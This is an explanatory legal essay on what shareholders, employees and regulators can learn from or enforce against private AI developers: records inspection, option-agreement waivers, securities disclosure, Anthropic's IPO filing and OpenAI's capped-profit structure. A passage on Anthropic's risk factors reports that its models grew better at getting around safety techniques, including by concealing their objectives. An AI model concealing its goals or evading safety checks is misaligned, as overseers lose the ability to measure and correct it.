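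The Harvard forum article notes that companies with thorough board records gain most from the amendments. A developer could therefore lawfully keep a safety dispute from its shareholders by taking proper minutes and leaving the dispute in staff messages. Shareholders could more easily obtain emails from a company that had failed to take minutes.

### What the tester would get

| Record | Likely result | Reason |
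|---|---|---|
| Board and committee minutes on the release or on safety testing | Yes | On the list |
| Slides or test summaries the directors used for a decision | Yes, if any exist | On the list |
| Full safety evaluations that stayed with staff | Probably not | He would need to meet the "compelling need" test |
| Messages between the chief executive and the testers | Probably not | Same test, unless Acme has no minutes |
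| Advice from Acme's lawyers | No | Attorney-client privilege |
| Annual financial statements | Only if he also wants to value his shares | Records must relate to his stated purpose |

Acme's chief executive made the release decision, and the directors received no regular reports on testing, so the minutes may not mention the release. In Keesling's case, Mitchell ordered the company to certify that records did not exist if it could not find them. Such a certificate could help the tester more than the minutes would, because it would be evidence that the board had no system for hearing about safety.

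Acme could redact anything not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose. If the directors discussed testing for ten minutes and a funding round for two hours, he would see only the record of the testing discussion.

He would also have to keep the records confidential. The Delaware Supreme Court once held that there was "no presumption of confidentiality" in these inspections (Delaware Lawyer, 2020), but the statute now lets a company impose reasonable restrictions on how a stockholder uses and shares the records it produces. The parties usually negotiate the terms. CNI first asked for a clause letting only the investor's lawyers see some documents, but dropped it within about two weeks. Acme would have a better argument for such a clause if its minutes described how the model helps people break into computer systems.

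The tester could use the minutes in a derivative suit, though he could not give them to a reporter. Court filings in Delaware are public unless a party shows good cause to keep part of them confidential, and outsiders learned from such filings how little Blue Bell's minutes contained about food safety. Acme could require him to agree in advance that everything it produced would count as part of his complaint, so that he could not quote one damaging sentence while keeping the rest of the minutes from the judge.

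This would take months. Keesling sent his valid demand in November 2025 and got his order in August 2026. Before that, the company had warned him that litigation would cost more than $300,000 and offered him $200,000 for his entire stake if both sides dropped their claims. Many former employees would accept such an offer, and then nobody would see the records.

### Signing the right away

The tester may have given up his inspection right when he accepted his options. Such waivers are fairly new, though at least one company was using them by early 2018. Perhaps the clearest sign of the practice, according to Delaware Lawyer (2022), came in 2020, when the National Venture Capital Association added a standard waiver of inspection rights to its model contracts. *Ask a MoFo*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes such waivers as a growing trend. It notes that a company cannot remove the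 right through its charter or bylaws, so it has to get each stockholder's agreement.

Option agreements are private, so it is hard to know how many companies use these waivers. *Bargaining Inequality* (2021), a law review article, reported that "unicorns", private startups worth more than $1 billion, regularly required employees to sign them. Investors seem to agree to them less often. Stradley Ronon's *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights* notes that the waiver is optional in the model investor agreement and that the firm does not typically see investors accept it.

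Cable (2025), in *Stock Options of Adhesion*, finds that many startup employees neither negotiate their option agreements nor look into them seriously, and compares them to consumers who accept standard terms. Cable also notes, as a reason not to rush into reform, that talented people keep joining startups and some make a great deal of money. That is a fair point about pay, but a large payout doesn't show that anyone could check how the board handled safety.

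The wording can be broad. In one standard clause collected by Law Insider, the signer promises never to bring a claim to exercise the inspection right and never to "voluntarily aid in any way" someone else's claim. If the tester had signed it, he might breach it just by helping the engineer with her claim.

Courts were slow to decide whether such waivers are enforceable. In 2020 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in a case about a shareholder of the e-cigarette maker Juul, who had bought 5,000 shares in 2018 and accepted two waivers by electronic signature. The court held that he could rely only on Delaware's inspection law but did not decide whether he had validly waived his rights under it, according to Duane Morris. The Delaware Supreme Court (2021) later enforced a waiver of a different right against "sophisticated and informed stockholders" who had lawyers and bargaining power.

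Mitchell applied that reasoning to Keesling. The waiver in Keesling's option agreement was clear, but he had signed a standard form without a lawyer, nobody had discussed the clause with him, and he was not sure what he owned. Mitchell did not accept that Keesling's successful career in healthcare made him a sophisticated investor. By contrast, a July 2026 ruling that Mitchell cites enforced a general release against a stockholder whose own lawyer had negotiated it.

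The tester would therefore have a good chance of escaping a waiver, although another judge might disagree and the Delaware Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the question. Even an unenforceable waiver can be effective, because some former employees will read it and never ask for records, and those who do ask will have one more issue to litigate.

Companies that are not corporations have even more freedom to restrict access to their records. Section 220 does not cover limited liability companies, the form OpenAI's capped-profit business took in its last years. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC*, the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld an operating agreement's waiver of members' inspection rights in a 2026 case because the members were sophisticated and had knowingly agreed to it.

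### How large investors get information

Large investors seldom need section 220 because they negotiate information rights when they invest. The model venture contract gives investors above a shareholding threshold ("major investors") annual and quarterly financial statements, a budget, and the right to visit the company and question its managers. These rights normally end when the company goes public.

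A fund with a board seat has still better access. Section 220 separately lets directors examine "other corporate records" as well as the formal ones, for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company must prove that a director's purpose is improper. A venture partner on Acme's board could ask for the full safety evaluations that the tester cannot get. But the partner would be a defendant in any oversight suit, and so has little reason to look for evidence that would support one.

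A company can also cut back an investor's contractual rights to information. Marc Abramowitz invested in Palantir in 2003 through a company called KT4 and later fell out with Palantir's executives. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies, Inc.*, he asked for information under his investors' rights agreement in August 2016. Two weeks later Palantir sued him for theft of trade secrets, and it then amended the agreement, reducing his rights. He could still seek records under section 220, and his suit led to the 2019 ruling on emails. Under the current closed list of records, he would probably get less.

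### How a listing changes the demand

If Acme were listed, the same statute and the same closed list would apply. The main difference is that a shareholder would start with more evidence. A fund could compare the newspaper story with Acme's annual report, in which the company said it followed its safety policy, and the fall in the share price would help show that the matter was serious. Prickett Jones, the firm that won the Paramount appeal, notes that shareholders drafting a demand usually have only public information. A private company's shareholders have much less of it, so they depend on reporters and on what they learned at work. The tester may know more about Acme's testing than any fund manager does, but if he uses that knowledge, he risks a claim that he broke his employment confidentiality agreement.

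Waivers matter less after a listing, because people who buy shares on an exchange do not sign an agreement with the company. Listed companies also publish their financial statements. A direct stockholder of OpenAI could use section 220 to request three years of financial statements in order to value the shares, without suspecting wrongdoing. These would be valuable because OpenAI had not told the public by June 2026 how much money it made, though they would come under confidentiality terms. OpenAI's stockholders are also entitled to a report on its public benefit every two years, without asking for it.

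### Demands against AI developers

No stockholder's demand to inspect the records of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because a demand is a private letter, and outsiders normally learn of it only if the company refuses and the stockholder sues.

Delaware's Section 220 never applied to the original xAI, because Elon Musk set the company up in Nevada. There, only holders of at least 15% of a company's shares can inspect its financial records. xAI's present owner, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation, and Texas has its own limits on inspecting records.

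The closest thing to a records demand at OpenAI came from Musk in 2023. OpenAI (2025) describes it in a court filing against him, so the account is hostile. Musk's lawyer asked for confidential internal documents, and Musk presented himself as a former donor and director worried about Microsoft's influence. When OpenAI tried to attach the usual restrictions, the lawyer replied that it would "regret this conversation". Musk got access without telling OpenAI that he was already building a competitor, and two weeks later he criticized OpenAI on national television.

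Musk had no stock, so OpenAI could have refused him without facing a suit under section 220. In February 2025, he and other investors bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and the bid included a request for access to its "books, and records" (Fortune, 2025). According to OpenAI's filing, one of the backers, Ron Baron, suggested on CNBC that the purpose was to get "behind the wall" at the company. OpenAI's board rejected the bid.

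## What must a private developer disclose, and who can sue over false statements?

A stockholder who uses section 220 gets records one demand at a time. Federal securities law requires some companies to publish much of the same information, but a private AI developer can raise billions of dollars without having to do so. The developer still may not lie to investors, but they have a much harder time enforcing that ban.

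### What makes a company report to the public

A company must start filing public reports when it sells shares in an offering registered with the SEC or lists them on an exchange. It must also do so if it has too many shareholders. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to a company with more than $10 million in assets if, at the end of its financial year, a class of its shares is held by at least 2,000 people, or by at least 500 who are not accredited investors. An individual is accredited if she has a net worth of more than $1 million, excluding her home, or earns more than $200,000 a year. The company has 120 days to register, and then files the same reports as a listed company, even if its shares are not traded on an exchange.

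The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind, which pushed large startups to go public. Google passed it in 2003 and filed for its IPO the following April. Facebook expected to pass it in 2011 and listed in 2012. Congress raised the limit that spring and excluded employees who had received their shares as pay.

Under section 12(g), companies count only holders of record, the names in their own share register. Suppose the register of Acme, a private company, lists 300 investment funds and 1,500 current and former employees who got their shares as pay. One of the funds is a special purpose vehicle with 400 members. About 2,200 people and institutions have a stake in Acme, but it has only 300 holders under section 12(g), because employees who got their shares as pay are left out and the vehicle counts as one holder. Acme would have to count the vehicle's members only if it knew, or had reason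 to know, that people were using the vehicle mainly to get around the limit.

Outsiders who buy shares from employees do count toward the limit, so a private company that let its staff sell freely could gain hundreds of holders in a year. This is one of the reasons for restrictions like those Anthropic put on transfers of its stock before it listed. A developer that controls who appears on its shareholder register can stay under the limit for as long as private investors keep funding it.

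### Raising billions in private

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register any sale of securities with the SEC unless an exemption applies. The exemption that matters most here covers private placements, which are sales to selected investors without a public offering. Under the SEC's Rule 506(b), a company can raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, plus up to 35 others, as long as it does not advertise. It then files a notice called Form D, which lists its directors and executives, the amount sold and the number of investors, but does not include financial statements or risks. If every buyer is accredited, the rule does not require the company to give them any information, so they get whatever they can negotiate.

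Private placements have become very large. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That is more than twice what Saudi Aramco raised in its 2019 IPO, then the largest in history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total fundraising by October at $141 billion. Companies once had to accept public disclosure to raise this much capital. OpenAI's recent cut to its planned private round suggests that private money is limited too, and that limit may do more than section 12(g) to make the company go public.

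Employees have more protection than venture funds. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), an animal-feed company sold unregistered shares to hundreds of its employees, including an electrician and a stenographer. The Supreme Court held that the exemption from registration covers offerings to investors who can fend for themselves, and that ordinary employees need the information registration would give them.

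Most private companies that pay staff in shares rely on the SEC's Rule 701, which lets them issue the shares without registering them. A company that sells more than $10 million worth in twelve months must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the investment's risks. Employees with options must get this information before they exercise them. A developer that pays AI researchers in stock would pass $10 million quickly. In 2018 the personal-finance company Credit Karma, then private, paid a $160,000 penalty for granting about $13.8 million in options without giving employees the required information. Losing the exemption is a greater danger for a company, because buyers of shares that it should have registered can sue to get their money back.

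The employees' document is the closest thing a private developer has to an annual report, though the company can require employees to keep it confidential. It covers safety problems only to the extent that they threaten the value of the shares. If the private Acme's document repeated the listed Acme's false statement that the company follows its testing policy, only employees would have read the statement.

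### Fraud in private sales

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, listed or not. An investor who sues under it must prove that the statement was false and would have mattered to a reasonable investor. She must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was, that she relied on the statement, and that it caused her a loss.

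Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), only people who bought or sold securities can sue. Acme's engineer exercised her options before the half-tested release and has kept her shares, so she has no claim under this rule. An employee who read the false sentence in the Rule 701 document and then exercised options a month after the release might have one.

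In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving out information does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. A private developer that never mentions its testing therefore takes little legal risk on this point, while one that publishes a detailed safety policy gives future plaintiffs statements to quote. Anthropic told investors that people suing it could cite what it has said publicly about the dangers of AI (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

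A company has less freedom to withhold information when it buys shares from its employees, because it knows far more than they do. Between 2006 and 2009 Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled maker of skin medicines, bought back employees' shares for $13,012 to $16,469 each. GlaxoSmithKline then bought the company for more than $68,000 a share. The SEC sued in 2011, alleging that Stiefel had hidden much higher valuations from the sellers. Cases like this are relevant to AI developers because their employees often sell shares in transactions the company arranges, at a price the company or its investors negotiated.

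### Proving reliance without a market price

Of the requirements for suing over a false statement, reliance is the one that most distinguishes private companies from listed ones. Basic Inc. denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, and then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, though many had presumably never read the denials. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let them sue as a class anyway. It reasoned that in an efficient market, where prices quickly reflect public information, anyone who trades at the market price relies on that information indirectly.

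In *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014), the Court declined to abandon the presumption, but let defendants defeat it before a class forms by showing that the statement had not affected the share price. To use the presumption, investors must show that the statement was public and material, that the shares traded in an efficient market, and that they themselves traded after the statement and before the truth came out.

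A private developer's shares do not trade in an efficient market. The company negotiates a price with investors every few months, and many of the statements that persuade them are in confidential files. Without the presumption of reliance, each buyer must prove separately that they relied on a false statement. This usually prevents a class action, because a judge can certify a damages class only if the questions its members have in common outweigh the individual ones.

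Suppose Acme, a private company, claims in a file sent to 60 funds that it follows its testing policy, and the funds invest $6 billion. An analyst at one fund asked about testing and kept the reply. A second fund copied the lead investor. A partner at a third had heard from a friend at Acme that the checks were half done, and invested anyway. The first fund has a decent claim, the second has a weak one and the third has none, and a judge would have to look into how each of the 60 decided to invest.

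With an average of $100 million each at stake, the funds could afford to sue separately. Losing the presumption of reliance hurts small holders most. An employee who spent $20,000 exercising options, for example, would probably pay a lawyer more to prove that she had relied on a sentence in a document than she could recover.

Investors do not always have to prove reliance. In *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume reliance where the fraud consists mainly of withholding facts that the defendant had a duty to disclose. California's securities statute lets a buyer sue the seller over a misleading statement without proving reliance. That could help investors who bought shares directly from OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. Those who bought from another shareholder would have a harder time suing the company, since it did not sell them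 the shares.

Large investors may have signed away part of their claim, because contracts for private shares often include a clause stating that the buyer relied only on the contract's written promises. Federal appeals courts disagree about the effect of these clauses. The court in Chicago treated one as barring the suit in *Rissman v. Rissman* (2000), while the court in Philadelphia held in *AES v. Dow Chemical* (2003) that such a clause makes reliance harder to prove but does not bar the suit.

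The funds must also prove that the lie caused them a loss. The private Acme has no share price to fall when the truth comes out, because its shares are repriced only at the next funding round. If that round comes nine months later at a higher valuation, as often happens at AI developers, the funds will struggle to show any loss.

### Liability for a prospectus

A public offering gives investors claims that are much easier to prove. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC to sell shares to the public. Buyers generally need not show that they read it or that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability only by proving that they investigated properly. Section 12(a)(2) also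 lets buyers sue whoever sold them the shares using a misleading prospectus.

The Supreme Court confined section 12(a)(2) to public offerings in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995). Three shareholders had sold Alloyd, a packaging company, to an investment firm for about $18.7 million plus an adjustment, and the year-end audit showed lower earnings than the parties had estimated. The contract entitled the buyers to a refund of about $815,000, but they sued to undo the entire purchase, arguing that the contract was a misleading prospectus. The Court held, five to four, that a prospectus is a document that describes a public offering. The documents for a private funding round are therefore not prospectuses, however much the round raises.

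After an IPO, investors can sue under Section 11 only if they can trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over, the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing is easy for someone who bought in the IPO itself, but it gets harder once existing shareholders start selling older, unregistered shares on the same exchange. Damages are measured from no more than the offering price, so investors who bought in the IPO have little to claim while the shares trade above it.

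Prospectus liability also affects what happens before anyone sues. The banks would need to prove they had investigated properly if sued, so their lawyers question executives and review internal documents. If Acme were preparing an IPO and its draft prospectus mentioned its testing policy, those lawyers would have a professional reason to ask whether the company had followed it. Venture funds in a private round investigate too, but they answer only to their own investors.

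### Regulators and private companies

The SEC can enforce Rule 10b-5 against a private company, and it need not prove that any investor relied on a statement or lost money. In March 2018, for example, it charged the blood-testing startup Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud in raising more than $700 million. Holmes had falsely claimed that the US military was using Theranos devices on the battlefield. She settled by paying $500,000, giving up voting control and accepting a ten-year ban on running a public company.

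Federal prosecutors also charged Holmes. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts about patients, who had received unreliable test results. The judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison.

Theranos also shows the weakness of leaving disclosure to negotiation. Many of its rich, experienced investors put in money without seeing audited accounts. Enforcement was also slow, with the SEC bringing its case more than two years after *The Wall Street Journal* first questioned the technology.

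The authorities have since used the same rules against private startups that exaggerated their AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, which had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors AI was completing customers' purchases when contractors were mostly doing it by hand.

The SEC also looked into OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining his internal communications as part of an inquiry into whether OpenAI had misled investors. A few days later, OpenAI announced that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about the company's statements to investors. No charges appear to have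 followed by December 2026. The SEC does not usually announce that it has closed an inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing or dropped the inquiry for another reason.

Regulators are more likely to learn about a private company's conduct if its staff can talk to them. The SEC forbids companies, including private ones, from obstructing employees who want to report possible violations. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements had discouraged employees from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. No penalty appears to have followed.

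New York's Martin Act of 1921 is broader. It lets the state's attorney general investigate and sue over misleading statements in the sale of securities in or from New York, and in a civil case she need not prove intent, reliance or loss. Private investors cannot sue under it. The act covers shares in private companies, and OpenAI has raised money from New York funds such as Thrive Capital, so the act probably applies to at least some of OpenAI's sales of securities.

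Even under this law, a case over safety statements would be difficult. In 2019 New York's attorney general went to trial against ExxonMobil, alleging that it had misled investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation. The judge ruled for Exxon because the state had not shown that the statements would have misled a reasonable investor. A developer that told investors it "takes safety seriously" would have a similar defense. Acme's claim to follow a particular testing policy is specific enough to be clearly false, but a judge would still ask whether investors had cared about it.

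### What Anthropic's listing made public

Anthropic's move from private to listed ownership shows what the duty to disclose adds. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, but gave no financial figures. For almost five months, the public depended on announcements and leaks. In late September, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relayed Reuters' figures from a leaked prospectus: a loss of $42 billion in 2025, mostly due to a $34 billion accounting charge, and $518 billion of computing commitments. Anthropic had not published these numbers, so investors could hardly have sued it over any errors in them.

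Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company amended it on 2 and 10 November. Together, the documents gave the public its first official account of several things:

- Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported. The operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz attributes the huge net loss to the rising value of notes that convert into stock, and counts the company as profitable.
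- In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also found that price cuts and contract discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million from the previous quarter.
- Anthropic had committed itself to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Rijo noted that the October version had left this total blank. The figure for Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week.
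- A small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, accounted for a large portion of revenue, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.
- The company also had to file important contracts and its governing documents as exhibits, including its agreements with investors.

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion in the leak to roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, and then to $895.4 billion in a registration statement. The three figures may not cover the same contracts, but investors can sue over the last one if it is materially false.

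Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline as a result, according to passages quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also doubted whether the entire insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

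Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the alignment of its models as a fairly ordinary problem. Chakravorti objects that the filing covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but not the risks to everyone else. He is right, but the SEC's rules on risk factors require a company to describe what makes the investment speculative or risky, so a harm to outsiders belongs there only if it could also harm the company.

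The filings gave the public new information on one safety question. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework, has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the paragraph about this threshold. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a major acceleration in its rate of development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

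The change on 2 November matters legally because a federal appeals court has held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. The court, which covers California, ruled in 2023 in a case about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal and then dismissed it without a ruling. Anthropic has not explained why it changed the paragraph, but a lawyer with that case in mind would have advised it to. Before the company filed to list, it could have left the same warning out of date without much legal risk.

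The filings still leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the claim. According to Zinner, Anthropic does not identify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. It also redacted some of its forecasts from the material it let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, publish. Anthropic published its August risk report voluntarily, and METR read an unredacted version. METR thought the public version understated how much development had sped up, and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

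Much of the detailed information about Anthropic's models still comes from voluntary documents like that report and the system cards released with new models, which it also published while private. Some state AI laws now require safety reports from large developers whether or not they are listed. With a listing, a false statement in a risk report can now distort a market price, and buyers can use the *Basic* presumption to sue together. Those who want to hold Anthropic to its safety policy will also have to check which version applied, because new ones took effect in April, May and July 2026.

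The S-1 form does not specifically require a company to disclose whether it has finished its own safety tests or what they found. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" in which companies would have to explain, among other things, who checks the AI and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. A truthful statement from Acme would have exposed the problem before the hospital break-in. Under the present rules, Acme could leave the skipped checks out of its prospectus if they were not material to investors and omitting them did not make anything else in the document misleading.

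Regular reporting after a listing has a similar gap. A listed company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule covers only attacks that compromise the company's own systems or data. If criminals used Acme's model to steal a hospital's patient records, they would not have compromised Acme's systems, so Acme would not have to report the theft under that rule.

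## What could investors in OpenAI's capped-profit company enforce?

Until October 2025, investors in OpenAI could enforce very little in court because they held contractual interests instead of stock, first in a partnership and later in a limited liability company (LLC). The contracts put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns. Investors in Delaware partnerships and LLCs can give up far more rights by contract than stockholders in a corporation, such as Acme's engineer and tester.

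### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and cannot sell shares. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap and anything above it would go to the nonprofit.

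By 2023, the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned a manager, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the operating company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Employees and most investors held stakes in a holding company that owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had a minority interest in OpenAI Global itself. None of these investors elected the nonprofit's directors. According to Fan and Nguyen, even Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. Instead of ordinary equity, it had a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it recovered a certain portion of its investment.

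OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance. For the first round, which included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the cap was 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million would reach it after receiving $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If that investor's share of the profits would have been $3 billion without a cap, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If the share were $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

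*Fortune* reported in 2019 that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors had different caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, apparently meaning the multiple for new investors. Under a cap of nine times, for example, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in under four years.

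A low cap could have cost investors a lot. Several venture firms bought stakes in April 2023 at a valuation of $29 billion, and by October 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Before dilution, their stakes would have grown to about 17 times what they paid, so any firm whose returns were capped at less than 10 times its investment would already have passed the cap.

The operating agreement opened with a boxed warning that advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The company might never make a profit, did not have to, and could reinvest all its cash. Its duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

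The unusual warning also had a practical legal purpose. An investor who sued because the board had sacrificed profit for safety would have to explain why they had signed an agreement permitting it. OpenAI backed the warning with rules for the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote where the mission and investors' interests might conflict, including on payouts to investors.

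### What the agreement could remove

Delaware's statutes on limited partnerships and LLCs let an agreement expand, restrict or eliminate the duties that managers owe to investors, including fiduciary duties. The main exception is the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise that Delaware law reads into every contract. Corporations have much less freedom, because even an exculpation clause leaves directors' duty of loyalty in place.

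Courts enforce a waiver of fiduciary duties only if its wording is clear. If an agreement is silent, managers owe much the same duties as corporate directors. OpenAI's agreement replaced the usual duties with a different one. OpenAI LP's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles for developing AGI. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that the LLC operating agreement created this duty by contract. The parts of the agreement that OpenAI has published do not settle whether managers also owed investors a lesser duty, but any such duty came second to the mission.

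The implied covenant is weaker than its name suggests. A court uses it to fill a gap in a contract with a term that the parties would clearly have agreed to if they had thought of it, and it cannot override what they wrote. Two Delaware Supreme Court cases show how this works:

- In *Dieckman v. Regency* (2017), a pipeline partnership had eliminated fiduciary duties, but it protected a merger with an affiliate from challenge if independent investors approved it. An investor alleged that the general partner had won that approval with a misleading document. The court let him sue, because no investor would have agreed to a protection that the general partner could obtain by deceiving them.
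- In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the consulting firm Booz Allen bought back two retired partners' shares at book value shortly before it sold a large part of its business, which cost them tens of millions of dollars. The firm's stock plan allowed the purchase, so the court ruled against them, three to two.

OpenAI's investors would have been closer to Booz Allen's retired partners, because the purple box left no gap in the agreement about whether the nonprofit could put the mission ahead of their returns. They would have had a better case if the board had lied to them to get their consent to something.

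Investors might also have tried to sue the nonprofit's directors personally. In USACafes, a 1991 case, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the directors of a company that manages a partnership can personally owe duties to the partnership. The main one is not to use their control to enrich themselves at its expense. But an agreement can waive this duty too, and most of OpenAI's directors had no equity in the business.

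| | Stockholder of an ordinary Delaware corporation | Investor in OpenAI's capped-profit company |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A proportional share, with no ceiling | A share up to a negotiated cap |
| Choosing the board | A vote, though founders may hold extra votes | No vote; the nonprofit had control |
| Duty of care | Applies, though the charter can rule out damages | The agreement could remove it |
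| Duty of loyalty | The company cannot remove it | The agreement could remove it or put the mission first |
| Derivative suit | Available, if the plaintiff gets past the board | Available in principle, but with few duties to enforce |
| Company records | Section 220, unless the stockholder has validly waived it | Whatever the agreement allowed |
| Fraud in the sale of the investment | Can sue | Can sue |

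The promise to put the mission first could in theory have helped an investor who thought OpenAI was being reckless. If OpenAI had skipped safety tests as Acme did, an employee with a stake could have argued that the company had broken its promise, because she had signed the same agreement. But the nonprofit's board decided what the mission required, and she would have had trouble showing that she had lost money, especially if the early release was profitable. No investor appears to have made such a claim.

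### The test in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, found out roughly a minute before the public did. Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to bring him back.

Some of the venture firms were also considering a lawsuit. One source in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) expected several firms to contribute to a suit to protect their investment, but it was unclear what they would allege. OpenAI's backers included Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. Most had bought in through the April offer, which gave them a cut of future profits but no control and limited leverage.

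Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters that employees had more leverage over the board than the venture firms did. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Reuters that the LLC structure could further insulate the directors from investors. Even if investors found a way to sue, he thought their case would be weak, because boards have wide latitude to make business decisions, including firing a founder.

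The investors' best argument might have been a conflict of interest. Fan and Nguyen point out that Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who removed Altman, was also developing Poe, an AI chat platform that competed with OpenAI. D'Angelo has described Poe as more of a collaborator. To claim disloyalty, investors would have had to show that he voted to fire Altman to help Poe, and that the operating agreement still gave them a duty of loyalty to enforce. Nothing public suggests they could have shown either.

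Ordinary stockholders would probably have lost such a suit too, under the business judgment rule, but they would not have needed to sue. Venture investors usually have the votes to replace directors, and Delaware law usually lets them do so by written consent, without a meeting. The lack of votes hurt OpenAI's investors more than the loss of fiduciary duties.

Employees and Microsoft reversed the decision, and no investor is known to have sued. Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new AI lab. On Monday nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join them unless the board stepped down and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who wanted one. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 had signed, according to The Irish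 Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, with a new three-member board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

The threat worked because the nonprofit's legal control was of little use without the staff. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had licensed its technology, so it could have hired OpenAI's researchers and continued their work. The board would have kept control of a company with about two dozen employees.

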